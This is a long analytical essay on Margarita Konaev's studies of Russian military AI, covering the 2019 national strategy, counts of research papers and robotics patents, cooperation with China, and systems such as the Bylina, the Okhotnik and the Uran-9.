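# Margarita Konaev on Russian military AI and its limits

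## Konaev's work and Russia's official AI ambitions

Margarita Konaev is a political scientist who studies how armed forces, particularly Russia's, use artificial intelligence (AI). She wrote most of her work on this subject at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where she was a research fellow and Deputy Director of Analysis. According to her CSET profile, she is now an adjunct senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. She holds a doctorate from the University of Notre Dame and also studies urban warfare and armed groups in the Middle East, Russia and Eurasia.

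Her main publications on Russian AI appeared between 2019 and 2021. In July 2019 she wrote about Russian technology for urban combat with Samuel Bendett, an analyst of Russian unmanned systems at the research organisation CNA. That October she published a short critique of Russia's new national AI strategy. A year later, *Russian AI Research 2010 to 2018* (Konaev and Dunham, 2020) surveyed the papers that Russian scientists had published in English. In August 2021 she released *Headline or Trend Line?*, on Chinese-Russian cooperation in AI, with Andrew Imbrie, Ryan Fedasiuk, Emily Weinstein, Katerina Sedova and James Dunham (CSET). Her chapter on military AI appeared that September in the research paper *Advanced military technology in Russia* (Bendett, Boulègue et al., 2021), and CSET issued a brief on robotics patents in November. Since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine she has written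 mainly about the war, including two essays with Owen J. Daniels, "Agile Ukraine, Lumbering Russia" and "The Russians Are Getting Better" (CNAS, *Margarita "Rita" Konaev*).

Konaev's studies of Russian AI draw on open sources: scientific papers, patents, official documents, Russian news reports and defence ministry announcements. Other researchers can check the counts of papers and patents. Ministry announcements are weaker evidence because the ministry chooses what to publicise and has an interest in looking advanced. In *Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy*, Nadibaidze (2022) uses similar material and warns that capabilities and spending are hard to assess from media reports and manufacturers' information.

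### Her judgment in two parts

*Russian AI-Enabled Combat* (Konaev and Bendett, 2019), the article on city fighting, concluded that Russia would probably not lead the world in AI in the near future, but that it would be unwise to underestimate the country's ability to use AI for its strategic goals. The same view recurs throughout the later work. Writing alone in Chatham House's *Military applications of artificial intelligence* (2021), Konaev argued more sharply that Russia "does not need to be an AI superpower" to use the technology successfully against the United States and NATO.

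Russia could trail other countries in AI and still benefit from it militarily. Leadership in AI depends on hardware, data, talent and investment, and Konaev and Dunham placed Russia behind the United States and China on most such measures. Military usefulness also depends on how an army applies the technology. Konaev argues that Russian strategists see AI as a way to strengthen what their forces already do well, such as electronic warfare (detecting, jamming or deceiving an enemy's radio, radar and satellite signals), reconnaissance, artillery fire and information operations. Simple software that helps a strong jamming unit choose its targets faster might therefore matter more than advanced software that no unit knows how to use.

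A warning against underestimating Russia is hard to refute, since almost any Russian success would support it. Konaev's Chatham House chapter is easier to test because she named the areas to watch: electronic warfare, unmanned systems, and information and cyber warfare. She conceded that sceptics had good reasons to doubt that Russia could write modern algorithms for electronic warfare, move its heavy combat drones beyond prototypes, or achieve strategic effects with AI-enabled information and cyber warfare.

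### What Putin has promised

In September 2017 President Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would "become the ruler of the world". Bendett (2018), in *In AI, Russia Is Hustling To Catch Up*, estimated Russia's annual domestic investment in AI at around 700 million rubles, or $12.5 million, when American and Chinese companies were spending billions. Some observers had taken Putin's remark as a hint at secret breakthroughs. Nadibaidze instead reads such rhetoric as presenting AI as a successor to space exploration and nuclear weapons, a field in which a great power has to be seen to compete. On that reading, the remark is good evidence of Russia's ambitions but not of its capabilities.

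Putin's statements in 2025 were more practical. In April he told the Military-Industrial Commission, which deals with weapons production and supply, to make and use more "protected domestic software and AI products" in automated battle command systems. These are part of command and control, the people, procedures and systems through which commanders direct their forces. According to the Kremlin transcript, *Meeting of the Military-Industrial Commission* (2025), he also wanted a constellation of reconnaissance and communication satellites to feed such a system in real time, and said that the first to use AI in the military sphere would have "huge advantages on the battlefield". A US Army study that December, the CRINK Alliance Project's *Russia Benefitting in Ukraine War From AI Collaboration With U.S. Adversaries* (2025), attributed Russia's failure to reach this goal to sanctions, capital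 flight and the departure of IT workers.

In November 2025, Putin ordered the creation of an AI headquarters to coordinate work on Russian generative models, which produce text and images, according to *Russia's Putin calls for national AI task force* (Bryanski, 2025). He called such models vital to sovereignty and worried that language models built abroad could shape the views of whole nations. The plan became a presidential commission in February 2026. The decree, as quoted in TASS's *Putin establishes presidential commission on AI development*, covers the economy, the social sphere and public administration. The headquarters therefore does not count as a military body, although better domestic models and more computing power could also help the armed forces.

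Official estimates of how far Russia lags in AI differ. *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*, by the Ukrainian military analyst Leonid Sokolov, cites a December 2025 assessment that Russia was three to five years behind the United States and China in generative AI. The assessment appeared on the website of a government-established AI centre at Moscow's Higher School of Economics. In November 2026 the digital development minister, Maksut Shadaev, put the lag behind the leading developers at six to eight months, according to Zvezda's *Путин предложил обновить Нацстратегию развития ИИ до 2036 года* (2026). The two estimates may measure different things, and Shadaev is responsible for the sector he was assessing.

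### Remote operation, automation and autonomy

Claims about AI in weapons need careful reading because officials and journalists often fail to distinguish between machines that a person steers, machines that follow a script and machines that determine their own actions. The S-70 Okhotnik, a heavy Russian combat drone, can illustrate the differences.

If the Okhotnik is remotely operated, a person on the ground steers it and fires its weapons over a radio link. An enemy can cut that person off by jamming the link. If its flight is automated, the drone follows instructions that engineers wrote in advance for taking off, passing set points and landing. Nobody needs to hold the controls, but the drone may have no suitable response to a radar that the engineers did not expect. Autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out a task, such as navigating or choosing a target, without a person directing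 each step and, Nadibaidze adds, without detailed rules for every situation. An autonomous Okhotnik would use its sensors to find a way around the unexpected radar. It could do this and still leave every decision to fire to a human being, so "autonomous" means little unless the task is specified. AI is a family of techniques, including computer vision (software that identifies objects in images or video), that can make autonomy possible but that a scripted flight does not need.

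In 2021 Konaev wrote that all Russian drones and unmanned ground vehicles, except experimental prototypes, were remotely operated. She also cited defence ministry reports that the Okhotnik had flown in "automated mode" for the first time and had practised working with a piloted Su-57 fighter. Taken literally, "automated mode" means a scripted flight. The eventual aim is for swarms of such drones to fly under AI control alongside piloted Su-57s, which would require autonomy that the test flight did not demonstrate. Sokolov writes that the Okhotnik received an AI system in 2025 but does not specify which tasks it performs. Just before the full-scale invasion, Nadibaidze judged that Russia was relatively better at remotely controlled and automated weapons than at integrating machine learning.

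### The 2019 strategy and its gaps

The national AI strategy was the first official plan that Konaev could compare with the rhetoric. Bendett (2019) reported in *Putin Orders Up a National AI Strategy* that Putin had set a deadline of 25 February 2019, but Putin did not sign the strategy until 10 October. It runs to 2030, with intermediate goals for 2024, and covers research, software, data, hardware, training and regulation. Its principles include technological sovereignty, the aim of relying on domestic rather than foreign technology. Konaev's main criticism, published by CSET, was that the plan would probably face delays without accountability and enforcement.

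Amendments to the strategy were due every three years, which meant October 2022. Putin signed the revision in February 2024, about sixteen months late. TASS counted around 40 pages of amendments, and DataGuidance's *Russia* lists new definitions among them, including one for large generative models.

Konaev found no direct mention of AI for national defence in the strategy and considered this a significant omission, given how actively the armed forces were pursuing robotics and better command and control. The full text, in CSET's *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019), largely supports her: it includes national security among the strategy's goals but attaches no military project or target to it. The omission probably slows the transfer of technology to the armed forces. Military and civilian projects need the same programmers, processors and labelled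 data, but the plan leaves out the defence ministry, so under the plan nobody is responsible for moving results from civilian laboratories to military units. However, the ministry had had its own robotics programme since 2014, and a public civilian document would be unlikely to contain secret plans. The changes that TASS and DataGuidance describe do not add a role for the armed forces, and the 2026 commission has no stated defence task either. Putin gave his military instructions of April 2025 to a separate body.

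Russia's AI strategy promises "priority access" to public data platforms for "Russian public authorities and organizations". Konaev contrasted this with President Donald Trump's 2019 executive order, which encouraged American agencies to open their data to private developers, and concluded that the Russian government wanted to serve itself first. If she is right, private firms would wait longer for the large, well-labelled datasets that machine learning needs, and would build their products later or not at all. But the strategy could instead mean priority for Russians over foreigners. "Organizations" may well include private Russian companies, and elsewhere the drafters wrote that the platforms should meet the needs of AI developers.

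The metrics in Russia's AI strategy are vague, as Konaev found. The strategy called for a "significant increase" in scientific articles, citations and registered inventions by 2024, and for the number of trained specialists to be "significantly increased". Officials can call almost any rise a success, so these goals give no warning when a programme is falling behind. The strategy left the target values to a later action plan. One of its few checkable goals was for Russia to develop, by 2024, microprocessors as fast and energy-efficient as any in the world. That goal was far out of reach. According to Sokolov, Russian industry hopes to master by 2030 a chip-making process that dates from 2011. NEI Magazine's *Putin links nuclear buildout to Russia's AI ambitions* reports that the strategy now includes a figure for AI's contribution to GDP, more than 11 trillion rubles ($141 billion) by 2030.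 This partly answers the criticism, though economists will struggle to isolate AI's contribution, and the figure doesn't measure military progress.

The drafters gave coordination to a government commission on digital development. Konaev objected that they did not say who would lead it, which agencies would belong to it or whom it would report to. Ministries that must give up data or money can stall when nobody has clear power to overrule them. The decree did require the government to report to the president every year, a safeguard she did not mention. A ministry notice, translated by CSET as *Development of Artificial Intelligence*, later announced an AI subcommittee under the economy minister, Maxim Reshetnikov, and Herman Gref, head of the state-owned bank Sberbank. The government added a headquarters in 2023 and, according to www1.ru's *Artificial Intelligence Development Center to be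 Established under the Government* (2025), a development centre under Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko in 2025. *Establishment of a headquarters in Russia to lead the AI industry* (2025), by the law firm KKMP, reports that by November 2025 Putin was complaining that an existing analytical centre lacked the administrative resources to manage the industry.

The presidential commission is the latest attempt. Grigorenko and Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy head of Putin's staff, chaired its July 2026 session, according to the Kremlin's *Meeting of the Commission on the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2026). Kommersant's *Путин включил Чернышенко в комиссию по вопросам ИИ* (2026) reported that on 26 November Putin made another deputy prime minister, Dmitry Chernyshenko, a co-chair. Russia now has named people in charge, which it lacked on paper in 2019, but it keeps creating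 coordinators, so it probably has not solved its coordination problem. Also on 26 November, Zvezda reported, Putin proposed updating the strategy to run until 2036 and asked the commission for a national action plan, though the 2019 strategy had already called for an action plan.

Russia's AI strategy lists possible funders, from the federal budget to private investors, but gives no sum, and Konaev could not tell whether anyone had secured the money. Putin's decree did instruct the government to make room for AI in each budget from 2020 to 2030, but agencies cannot hire people or order equipment with an instruction alone. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Russian AI Policies* (2022) describes later policies that supplied funding and identified recipients. CSET's *Draft resolutions have been prepared concerning the allocation of 16.5 billion rubles* (2021) shows that fifteen months after Putin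 signed the strategy, the economy ministry was still publishing draft rules for distributing the subsidies, worth about $217 million at the time.

With little private investment in Russian AI, Konaev expected the state and its companies to do "the heavy lifting", which she thought would be difficult for a stagnating economy under sanctions. AI projects would have to compete with other state spending, and when revenue fell, there would be few private backers to keep them going. This was the strategy's only weakness that better drafting could not have fixed. In the passage TASS quotes, the 2024 revision acknowledged that restrictions by "unfriendly countries" in 2022 and 2023 had created new challenges for the strategy.

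## What research, patents and Chinese partnerships show

In three studies written with CSET colleagues in 2020 and 2021, Konaev compared Russia's AI ambitions with counts of scientific papers, robotics patents, and joint research and investment with China. Such counts indicate how much effort a country puts into a field and where that effort goes. They measure quality poorly and omit work that scientists and companies don't disclose.

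### Research papers

Konaev and Dunham identified AI papers with an automated classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories. A search for the words "artificial intelligence" would miss many papers on, say, recognising faces in video. Specialists disagree about what counts as AI research, and they derived the classifier's definition from arXiv, an online repository where scientists post papers in computer science, physics and other subjects. The classifier could then pick out papers of the same kind elsewhere.

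They searched Microsoft Academic Graph, a large scholarly database, for English-language AI papers from 2010 to 2018 with at least one author at a Russian institution. The database included about nine in ten of the AI articles in two rival databases, Dimensions and Web of Science. Only 33 papers by Russian-affiliated scholars were in Dimensions but not in Microsoft Academic Graph.

The search produced 7,095 Russian papers. Over the same years American researchers published 271,464 and Chinese researchers 262,112, or about 38 and 37 for every Russian paper. The gap varied by field:

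| Field | US papers per Russian paper | Chinese papers per Russian paper |
|---|---|---|
| All AI research | 38 | 37 |
| Papers labelled "artificial intelligence" | 23 | 22 |
| Algorithms | 34 | 46 |
| Machine learning | 58 | 36 |
| Computer vision | 42 | 64 |

Russia was furthest behind the United States in machine learning and furthest behind China in computer vision, of these fields. Although computer vision was one of the subjects Russian scientists published on most, Russia was further behind in it than in AI research as a whole. This matters for the armed forces because a drone needs computer vision to recognise a target by itself.

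Russia's smaller population explains only part of this. Konaev and Dunham cite 3,075 researchers per million people in Russia, 4,205 in the United States and 1,089 in China. Multiplied by population, those rates mean that the United States and China each had a little over three times as many researchers as Russia. Differences in funding explain more. The UNESCO figures in their notes imply that the United States spent about 12 times as much on research and development as Russia, and China about 9 times as much. Even so, Russian scientists published far fewer AI papers in English than one would expect from either their numbers or their budgets.

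Konaev and Dunham offer several other reasons. The state supplied nearly 70 percent of Russian science funding, a very high share for a developed country, and businesses added little. The search company Yandex was the only business among the 20 institutions with the most AI papers. Researchers aged 40 to 59, usually the most productive group, made up less than a third of the Russian total, compared with nearly 60 percent in countries with high output. Russia also struggled to attract scientists and to stop them emigrating, and it ranked 48th of 132 countries in an international index of talent. China ranked only 42nd, however, so Russia's weak record on talent cannot explain much of China's lead.

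Security vetting was another obstacle. In 2015 the journal *Nature* reported that scientists at Moscow State University had to submit papers to the Federal Security Service, even when the work had no apparent military or industrial importance. University officials denied this. Vetting would also make publication counts understate how much research was done, because blocked papers are not counted. Konaev and Dunham do not estimate how much each obstacle contributed.

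Russian specialists reached a similar conclusion. The *Artificial Intelligence Almanac* (2021), from the NTI Competence Center for Artificial Intelligence at MIPT, a Moscow research centre, described the country's AI industry as lagging and recommended spending three to five times as much on AI research. The centre had an interest in larger research budgets but no reason to exaggerate Russia's weakness for a foreign audience.

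The trend was more encouraging than the totals. Russia's annual output of AI papers grew more than sixfold between 2010 and 2018. The most notable jump, from 673 to 1,003, came between 2014 and 2015. Konaev and Dunham link this jump partly to Project 5–100, a federal programme that aimed, but failed, to lift five Russian universities into the world's top 100 by 2020. From 2013 the leading universities focused on publishing in journals that international databases cover, so some of the growth may be work that scientists would previously have published in Russian, or not at all.

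Kotsemir (2024), of Moscow's Higher School of Economics, found the same pattern in Scopus, another international database, using a much narrower definition of AI. Russian output rose about fivefold from 2010 to 2018, while the world total little more than doubled, so Russia was gaining ground and not simply following a global boom. This check is limited, because the pressure to publish internationally would have raised a Scopus count too.

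Konaev and Dunham searched for the Russian terms for "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" and found very little, but they could not tell whether Russian scientists had written few such papers or their journals were missing from the database. Russians would have needed about 20,000 more papers, nearly three times their English-language output, to narrow the American lead to 10 to 1. The comparison with China is probably fairer, since an English-only search also leaves out Chinese-language papers.

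Counts of open papers leave out secret defence research, a more serious omission because this work matters most for weapons. Russian rules forbid scientists to publish work with military applications, and Konaev and Dunham judged that the defence ministry led universities and private companies in Russia's work on emerging technologies. They quote a deputy defence minister, Nikolai Pankov, who said that 279 of the ministry's 388 research institutions were in military schools and that most of those were working on AI, robotics and related subjects. Carnegie notes that international AI rankings also leave out military programmes.

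It still bears on that work indirectly, because AI has both civilian and military uses and military laboratories recruit from the same universities. A country that trains few specialists in machine learning will have few to put on secret projects. But one good team can matter more than a national total. The Russian start-up NtechLab won a prize in a 2017 face recognition contest held by IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services.

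### Robotics patents

Patents are a somewhat closer measure of usable machines than research is. In *Trends in Robotics Patents* (2021), Konaev and Abdulla examined 72,618 robotics patents from 88 countries between 2005 and 2019. Inventors often file for the same invention in several countries, so Konaev and Abdulla grouped related filings into one family and credited it to the country of the first application. They counted a family only if a patent office had granted at least one patent in it. They also excluded utility models, a cheaper form of protection with a lower standard of novelty.

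Russia ranked sixth in robotics patents with 1,701, or 2.3 percent of the world total, far behind China's 25,154. But it ranked third in military robotics patents, with 76 of 446, after the United States with 117 and China with 111. That 17 percent share was about seven times its share of all robotics patents. Military inventions made up 4.5 percent of Russian robotics patents, compared with 1.2 percent of American ones and 0.4 percent of Chinese ones.

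Konaev and Abdulla read this as a sign that inventors were following the priorities of Russian leaders, who wanted military robots to reduce casualties and gain an advantage in combat. The Degtyarev Plant, an arms maker within the state conglomerate Rostec, was one of the leading patent recipients. Its patents covered steering, navigation, range and automation for unmanned ground vehicles.

The contrast also reflects how weak civilian robotics was. Russian factories had six industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers, against a world average of 113. With so little civilian invention, even a modest military effort would look large by comparison. That effort produced only about five patents a year, and none in 2012, so a few filings by one factory could change the country's rank.

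Differences between patent offices complicate the comparison further. In 2019 the Russian office granted about 75 percent of applications, while the American and Chinese offices each granted less than 43 percent, so the comparison may overstate Russia's position. Secrecy has the opposite effect, because inventors must disclose some details to obtain a patent. A Rostec executive complained that neither the defence ministry nor Russian arms companies had registered any patents abroad. Konaev and Abdulla found third place more revealing because Russian defence inventors were so reluctant to file.

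The patents suggest that Russia was building robots for its army, but they offer little evidence that it was equipping them with AI. Of the 1,116 robotics patents worldwide with AI features, only 12 were Russian. Even if all 12 were military, the other 64 of Russia's 76 military patents had no AI features.

A patent also doesn't show that a weapon is ready for military use. Examiners check whether an invention is new, not obvious and capable of industrial use, but not whether a factory can build it in quantity, its radio link survives jamming or soldiers can repair it in the field. Konaev and Abdulla caution that patents are not the same as innovation or adoption, and that a country can make great progress in military robotics without filing any.

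### Partnership with China

Russia might have made up for its thin base at home by working with China, a stronger partner. In 2019 the two countries announced a joint fund for high-tech projects, with an initial $1 billion and a focus on AI, according to RUSSOFT's *Huawei plays star role in new China-Russia AI partnership*. The South China Morning Post reported that Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, was offering grants and joint agreements to Russian universities. The two governments declared 2020 and 2021 years of scientific and technological cooperation. In 2021 the head of US Strategic Command, Admiral Charles Richard, called the wider partnership a "rapidly growing threat", according to Breaking Defense's *STRATCOM Commander Warns Of China-Russia Coordination*.

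CSET's *Headline or Trend Line?*, by Konaev and five co-authors, compares the announcements with results. They found 296 English-language AI papers that Chinese and Russian researchers wrote together between 2010 and 2019. The annual number was 14 times higher at the end than at the start, but the starting number was tiny. Joint papers made up about 2 percent of Russia's AI output and less than 0.1 percent of China's. The Russian percentage implies that the country produced well over the 7,095 papers counted in the 2020 study, which covered only one year less, so the two studies probably used different sets of papers.

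The United States was a more important scientific partner for China and Russia than they were for each other. American and Chinese researchers produced about 129 times as many joint AI papers as Chinese and Russian researchers. The study's ratios also imply that Russians wrote roughly two and a half times as many AI papers with Americans as with Chinese colleagues. Fiala and Maltseva, who analysed 1.38 million Russian publications in every discipline up to May 2022, likewise found the United States and Germany among Russia's most frequent partners. International papers made up about 30 percent of Russian output but drew around 70 percent of its citations. Just before the full-scale war, Russia's most visible science therefore depended heavily on foreign collaboration, much of it with countries that would soon impose sanctions.

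Investment was more erratic. Konaev and her colleagues counted 12 private AI investment deals between the two countries from 2016 to 2019, worth $879 million in total, and five more of undisclosed value. The yearly totals were $182 million, $517 million, $100 million and $80 million, so 2017 accounted for almost 60 percent of the money. They found no disclosed investment in 2020, then more than $300 million by January 2021. They describe this as an upward trend, but with so few deals, one or two large ones could account for it.

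Most of the money went from Russia to China, where Russian investors backed e-commerce, self-driving technology and medical services. Such investments might earn a profit or give Russians some access to Chinese know-how, but they did not pay for laboratories or engineers in Russia. CSET's *In & Out of China*, a later overview, confirms that Chinese investors had put little capital into Russian AI up to 2021. Its deal values are the full sums a company raised in a funding round, including money from investors in other countries. If the earlier study counted the same way, $879 million overstates what Chinese and Russian investors contributed.

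The American share is less clear. In their summary, Konaev and her colleagues describe Chinese-Russian AI investment as larger than American-Russian investment, and American investment in Russia as negligible. Yet they also call the United States Russia's "primary destination for AI investment". Both can be true if Russian investors put only slightly more into American companies than into Chinese ones, so that the small Chinese investment in Russia made the Chinese-Russian total larger. The statements may also refer to different years. Either way, the data do not support the idea that China was financing Russian AI before the war.

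Konaev and her co-authors acknowledged that their measures of papers and private deals covered only specific aspects of a much broader relationship. Those measures would leave out a product such as the camera that NtechLab released with the Chinese company Dahua, any secret military cooperation, and probably most spending by a government fund.

### Russia's position since 2021

The three studies describe a Russia that still had access to Western journals, partners and investors. More recent counts show its output of AI papers still growing, but more slowly than the world's. In Kotsemir's data, Russia published 854 AI papers in 2023, more than in any earlier year, but its share of the world total fell from a peak of 1.38 percent in 2020 to 0.82 percent. It ranked 25th for 2021 to 2023. Russian papers averaged 3.8 citations each, compared with 6.1 for the world, 6.9 for China and 10.8 for the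 United States.

Papers at leading conferences are a more demanding test. *Russia on the Global Artificial Intelligence Scene* explains that computer scientists present most of their original results at conferences rather than in journals. In September 2026 Skoltech (2026), a research institute in Moscow, said it had contributed about 20 percent of Russia's papers at ten top AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, and more than 300 papers since 2020. That implies very roughly 1,500 papers for the whole country, or some 250 a year across all ten conferences. It also suggests that a handful of institutions produce much of Russia's best work, so losing a few teams would hurt the country's research.

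*The Russian and Global Artificial Intelligence Market* (Moskvitin, 2026) reports that Russia's AI market grew at about the same pace as the world's between 2020 and 2025, so its share remained extremely small. The leading countries invest far more, with private AI investment in 2025 reaching $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026).

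Russia's wider scientific base has also weakened. Russian scientists published 100,900 papers in journals that Scopus covers in 2024, 24 percent fewer than in 2021 and the lowest number since 2017, according to the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media. Part of the drop may come from scientists turning to Russian journals, after a shift away from them probably inflated the earlier growth. www1.ru's *Russia spends 6 times less on science than Israel* (2026) puts the federal budget for civilian science at 0.36 percent of GDP, the lowest level in 15 years, although the government planned an 18.5 percent increase for 2025. Russia still ranked eighth in the world for total spending on civilian research in 2024, and the state remained the main source, according to www1.ru's *Russia Ranks 8th Globally in Civil Research and Development Investment* (2026).

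## How Russia's armed forces sought to use AI before 2022

In her 2019 article with Bendett and her 2021 Chatham House chapter, Konaev examined what Russia's armed forces intended to do with AI, which counts of papers and patents cannot show. The two works discuss more than a dozen Russian systems, few of which were in regular service.

### AI as an amplifier

Konaev contrasts the Russian view of AI as an amplifier of existing strengths with an American tendency to look to new technology to solve military problems.

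The main target is the enemy's command and control. Russian planners expect to face a stronger opponent, above all the United States and NATO, whose weapons rely on satellite communications, GPS and high-bandwidth internet. If Russian forces cut those links, Western units struggle to act together. AI could shorten the time between finding a transmitter and attacking it. *The Rise of Russia's Military Robots* (Allik, Fahey and colleagues, 2021) quotes a 2018 speech that supports this reading, in which Valery Gerasimov, chief of the General Staff, named the enemy's state command system as a priority target.

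One of Konaev's examples of Russian innovation did not depend on AI. In July 2014, Russian forces used small drones to find Ukrainian troops and send their positions to artillery in near real time. Konaev credits the technique with destroying four Ukrainian brigades. Software that spots vehicles in drone video would speed up this method without changing it.

Russia also wanted AI for its own command and control. In November 2019 the defence ministry announced a system that would gather data from drones, satellites and troops, then rank a commander's options by their chance of success, according to Allik and colleagues. Konaev and Bendett described a similar plan to connect aircraft, helicopters and missile batteries in Crimea, and warned that such systems would depend on secure communications. An earlier Russian system for front-line units had entered production by 2018, but its data links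 were unreliable and vulnerable to jamming, according to *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. Russian planners hoped to exploit the same weakness in NATO's forces.

### Electronic warfare and the Bylina system

Russian media had described at least one electronic warfare system, the RB-109A Bylina, as having AI. It acts as a command post for jammers. www1.ru reports that it travels on five trucks and can direct dozens of jamming stations at once.

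Suppose an enemy battalion switches on a radio. Konaev's chapter and Interfax's *Russian Armed Forces to be supplied with AI-based electronic warfare systems*, which summarises an April 2020 report in the newspaper Izvestia, describe roughly this sequence:

1. Bylina has already connected itself to higher headquarters, to battalion and company command posts, and to individual jamming stations.
2. It detects the signal and identifies the source within seconds as a radio, and not, for example, a radar or a satellite.
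3. It chooses a way to suppress the radio.
4. It picks a jamming station for the task, avoiding interference with friendly stations.
5. It sends that station the order.

None of these steps requires a human operator, but they do not necessarily require machine learning either. Engineers could store the signatures of known transmitters and write rules that match each type to a jammer. Machine learning would help more with unfamiliar signals, or with many overlapping ones. Konaev lists better signal classification among the possible benefits of AI. She called Bylina an "automated decision-support system", and the news reports do not explain which method it uses.

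Izvestia's experts said that Bylina would make electronic warfare 40 to 50 percent more efficient. *Russia's Armed Forces Test and Refine Electronic Warfare Capability* (McDermott, 2020) attributes the same figure to one man, Viktor Murakhovsky, editor of a Russian defence magazine. Nobody can check the figure, because neither Interfax nor McDermott gives a baseline or explains whether the gain means more targets jammed, faster jamming or fewer operators.

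Konaev contrasted this claim with the views of experts who were "highly sceptical" that Russia could develop modern AI algorithms and who expected no sudden improvement in its electronic warfare. Her footnote cites only Stefanick, who wrote in 2019, before Izvestia published its figure, so his doubts concern Russian algorithms in general and are not based on any test of Bylina. Konaev shared the doubts about algorithms but still thought AI could help Russian electronic warfare units make decisions faster.

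The evidence that Bylina exists is stronger than the evidence that it works as promised. The defence ministry said it first tested the system during the Zapad exercise in 2017, and observers reported seeing one in the Donbas region of eastern Ukraine in summer 2018. The ministry planned to finish deliveries by 2025. In October 2023 www1.ru wrote that Bylina appeared to have entered service, without official confirmation of its use at the front. Three months later a Ukrainian unit reported hitting one. LB.ua's *Defence Forces first hit Russian Bylina electronic warfare system* (2024) quotes a Telegram channel that said Russia had sent it to the front early because of heavy losses of other equipment. Izvestia had promised many more, since every military district has an electronic warfare brigade of four battalions and a company, but these reports do not establish that all the brigades received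 the system.

### Drones and ground robots

Konaev found in 2021 that people remotely operated all Russian aerial drones and ground vehicles beyond the prototype stage, but her finding did not cover vehicles at sea. In the same Chatham House volume, Bendett and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle, the Vityaz, that reached the bottom of the Mariana Trench in 2020. One of its developers said AI had made it completely autonomous. Autonomy is easier on the sea floor in one respect, because a vehicle there meets no traffic, civilians or enemy infantry.

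Russia still found remotely operated drones useful. Defence Minister Sergei Shoigu said the Russian fleet had about 2,000 drones, and around 70 had been used in Syria, mostly for reconnaissance. But Russia had no drones that could carry out strikes, and Allik and colleagues thought this left it almost two decades behind the United States.

The Okhotnik and the Altius were meant to close that gap. Konaev expected the Okhotnik to matter most in a large war, where it could attack long-range air defences, strike deep inside enemy territory and protect piloted aircraft. Russia had been developing the Altius, a long-range drone, since 2011. Its developers promised AI for command and control, and more autonomy in navigating, identifying targets and possibly attacking them. The Okhotnik and the Altius-U, a later version of the Altius, first flew in August 2019. Konaev judged that work on heavy combat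 drones had gone much more slowly than Moscow wanted. She cited analysts who expected Russian developers to concentrate on smaller, cheaper drones instead.

Officials repeatedly changed the Okhotnik's schedule. They first planned series production for 2025, according to The War Zone's *Now Russia Wants Its First Okhotnik Combat Drone In Service By 2024*. In August 2020, after the defence ministry asked for faster work, the head of the United Aircraft Corporation promised deliveries from 2024. An official of the Military-Industrial Commission repeated that date in April 2021, when only one prototype was flying, according to Shephard Media's *Russia looks ahead to 2024 for Okhotnik rollout*. In May 2022 the head of Rostec told Putin that production and deliveries would begin in 2023, according to Rostec (2022). By January 2024, production was expected to start in the second half of that year.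 In August another Rostec manager said that engineers were still working on the drone's shortcomings, according to Interfax's *S-70 Okhotnik heavy combat drone undergoes trials*.

On 5 October 2024 a Russian jet, apparently an Su-57, shot down an Okhotnik drone over Ukrainian-held territory near Kostyantynivka. Analysts thought that the drone's operators had lost control of it, possibly because of Ukrainian jamming, according to the BBC's *Mystery of Russia's secret weapon downed in Ukraine*. The pilot presumably destroyed it to keep it out of Ukrainian hands. Russia is thought to have built only four prototypes, and the BBC concluded that the aircraft was not ready for production. In July 2026 the defence news site Großwald reported in *Russia's S-70 Okhotnik* that the promised series production had "not visibly materialised", so Russia seems to have missed the 2024 date. The Okhotnik was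 more than a display model, since it flew over a war zone, but its loss suggests that it still depended on a radio link that could fail.

The Advanced Research Foundation, a state agency that funds risky defence research, worked with a robotics company to build the Marker, an armed ground vehicle, as a test bed. Its engineers used it to try out computer vision, autonomous movement, voice control and the coordination of several machines. Because the project was about software, it is Konaev's best evidence that Russia was working on autonomy itself. It is weak evidence of what soldiers had, because a test bed can succeed without the army ever buying it. The Okhotnik's record after 2021 is better documented than that of the Marker or the Altius.

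Konaev noted that richer armies than Russia's had also struggled with robots meant to move over rough ground. In 2011 the US Army cancelled a six-wheeled robot that was too heavy for helicopters to carry, and in 2015 the Marines gave up on a four-legged one because its noise gave away troops' positions. Her description of what Russia operated remained accurate for some years. According to TASS's *Introduction of AI technologies in military requires special attention* (2025), Defence Minister Andrei Belousov dated the first deliveries of drones with automatic target acquisition and autonomous navigation to 2025.

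### The Uran-9 in Syria

The Uran-9 is the easiest system to judge against what was promised, because a researcher at a defence ministry institute described its failures in detail. It is an unmanned ground vehicle the size of a small tank, armed with a 30 mm cannon, a machine gun and missiles. Its designers intended an operator to control it from up to three kilometres away. In May 2018 the military revealed that it had tested the vehicle in Syria.

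Konaev and Bendett wrote that officials admitted the vehicle's failure a month later. But the researcher, Andrei Anisimov, had presented his findings at a conference in early April, before the announcement. *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots* (Bendett 2018) lists the vehicle's faults. Among low-rise buildings, operators could control the Uran-9 only from 300 to 500 metres away, between a tenth and a sixth of the planned distance. They lost control of it 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. The vehicle could fire only while stationary, and its sensors could not identify targets more than two kilometres away. It also had problems with the wheels and springs of its running gear. Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia’s unmanned mini-tank* adds that the cannon had six delays and one complete failure.

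AI could have helped with only some of these problems. Buildings weaken radio signals, so a vehicle that could drive itself would be less likely to be stranded when the link failed. Operators also struggled to understand the battle from the vehicle's sensor data, and Konaev and Bendett suggested that limited AI might interpret some of it for them. But the vehicle first needed ordinary engineering work to stabilise the gun for firing on the move and to strengthen the running gear.

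The ministry soon claimed to have solved the major problems, Konaev and Bendett reported, and was "supposedly" accepting the Uran-9 into service as of January 2019. They cited no second combat trial that would confirm the repairs. One upgrade, reported in September 2018, increased the number of rocket-propelled thermobaric weapons from six to twelve, according to Allik and colleagues, but it did not improve the vehicle's radio link.

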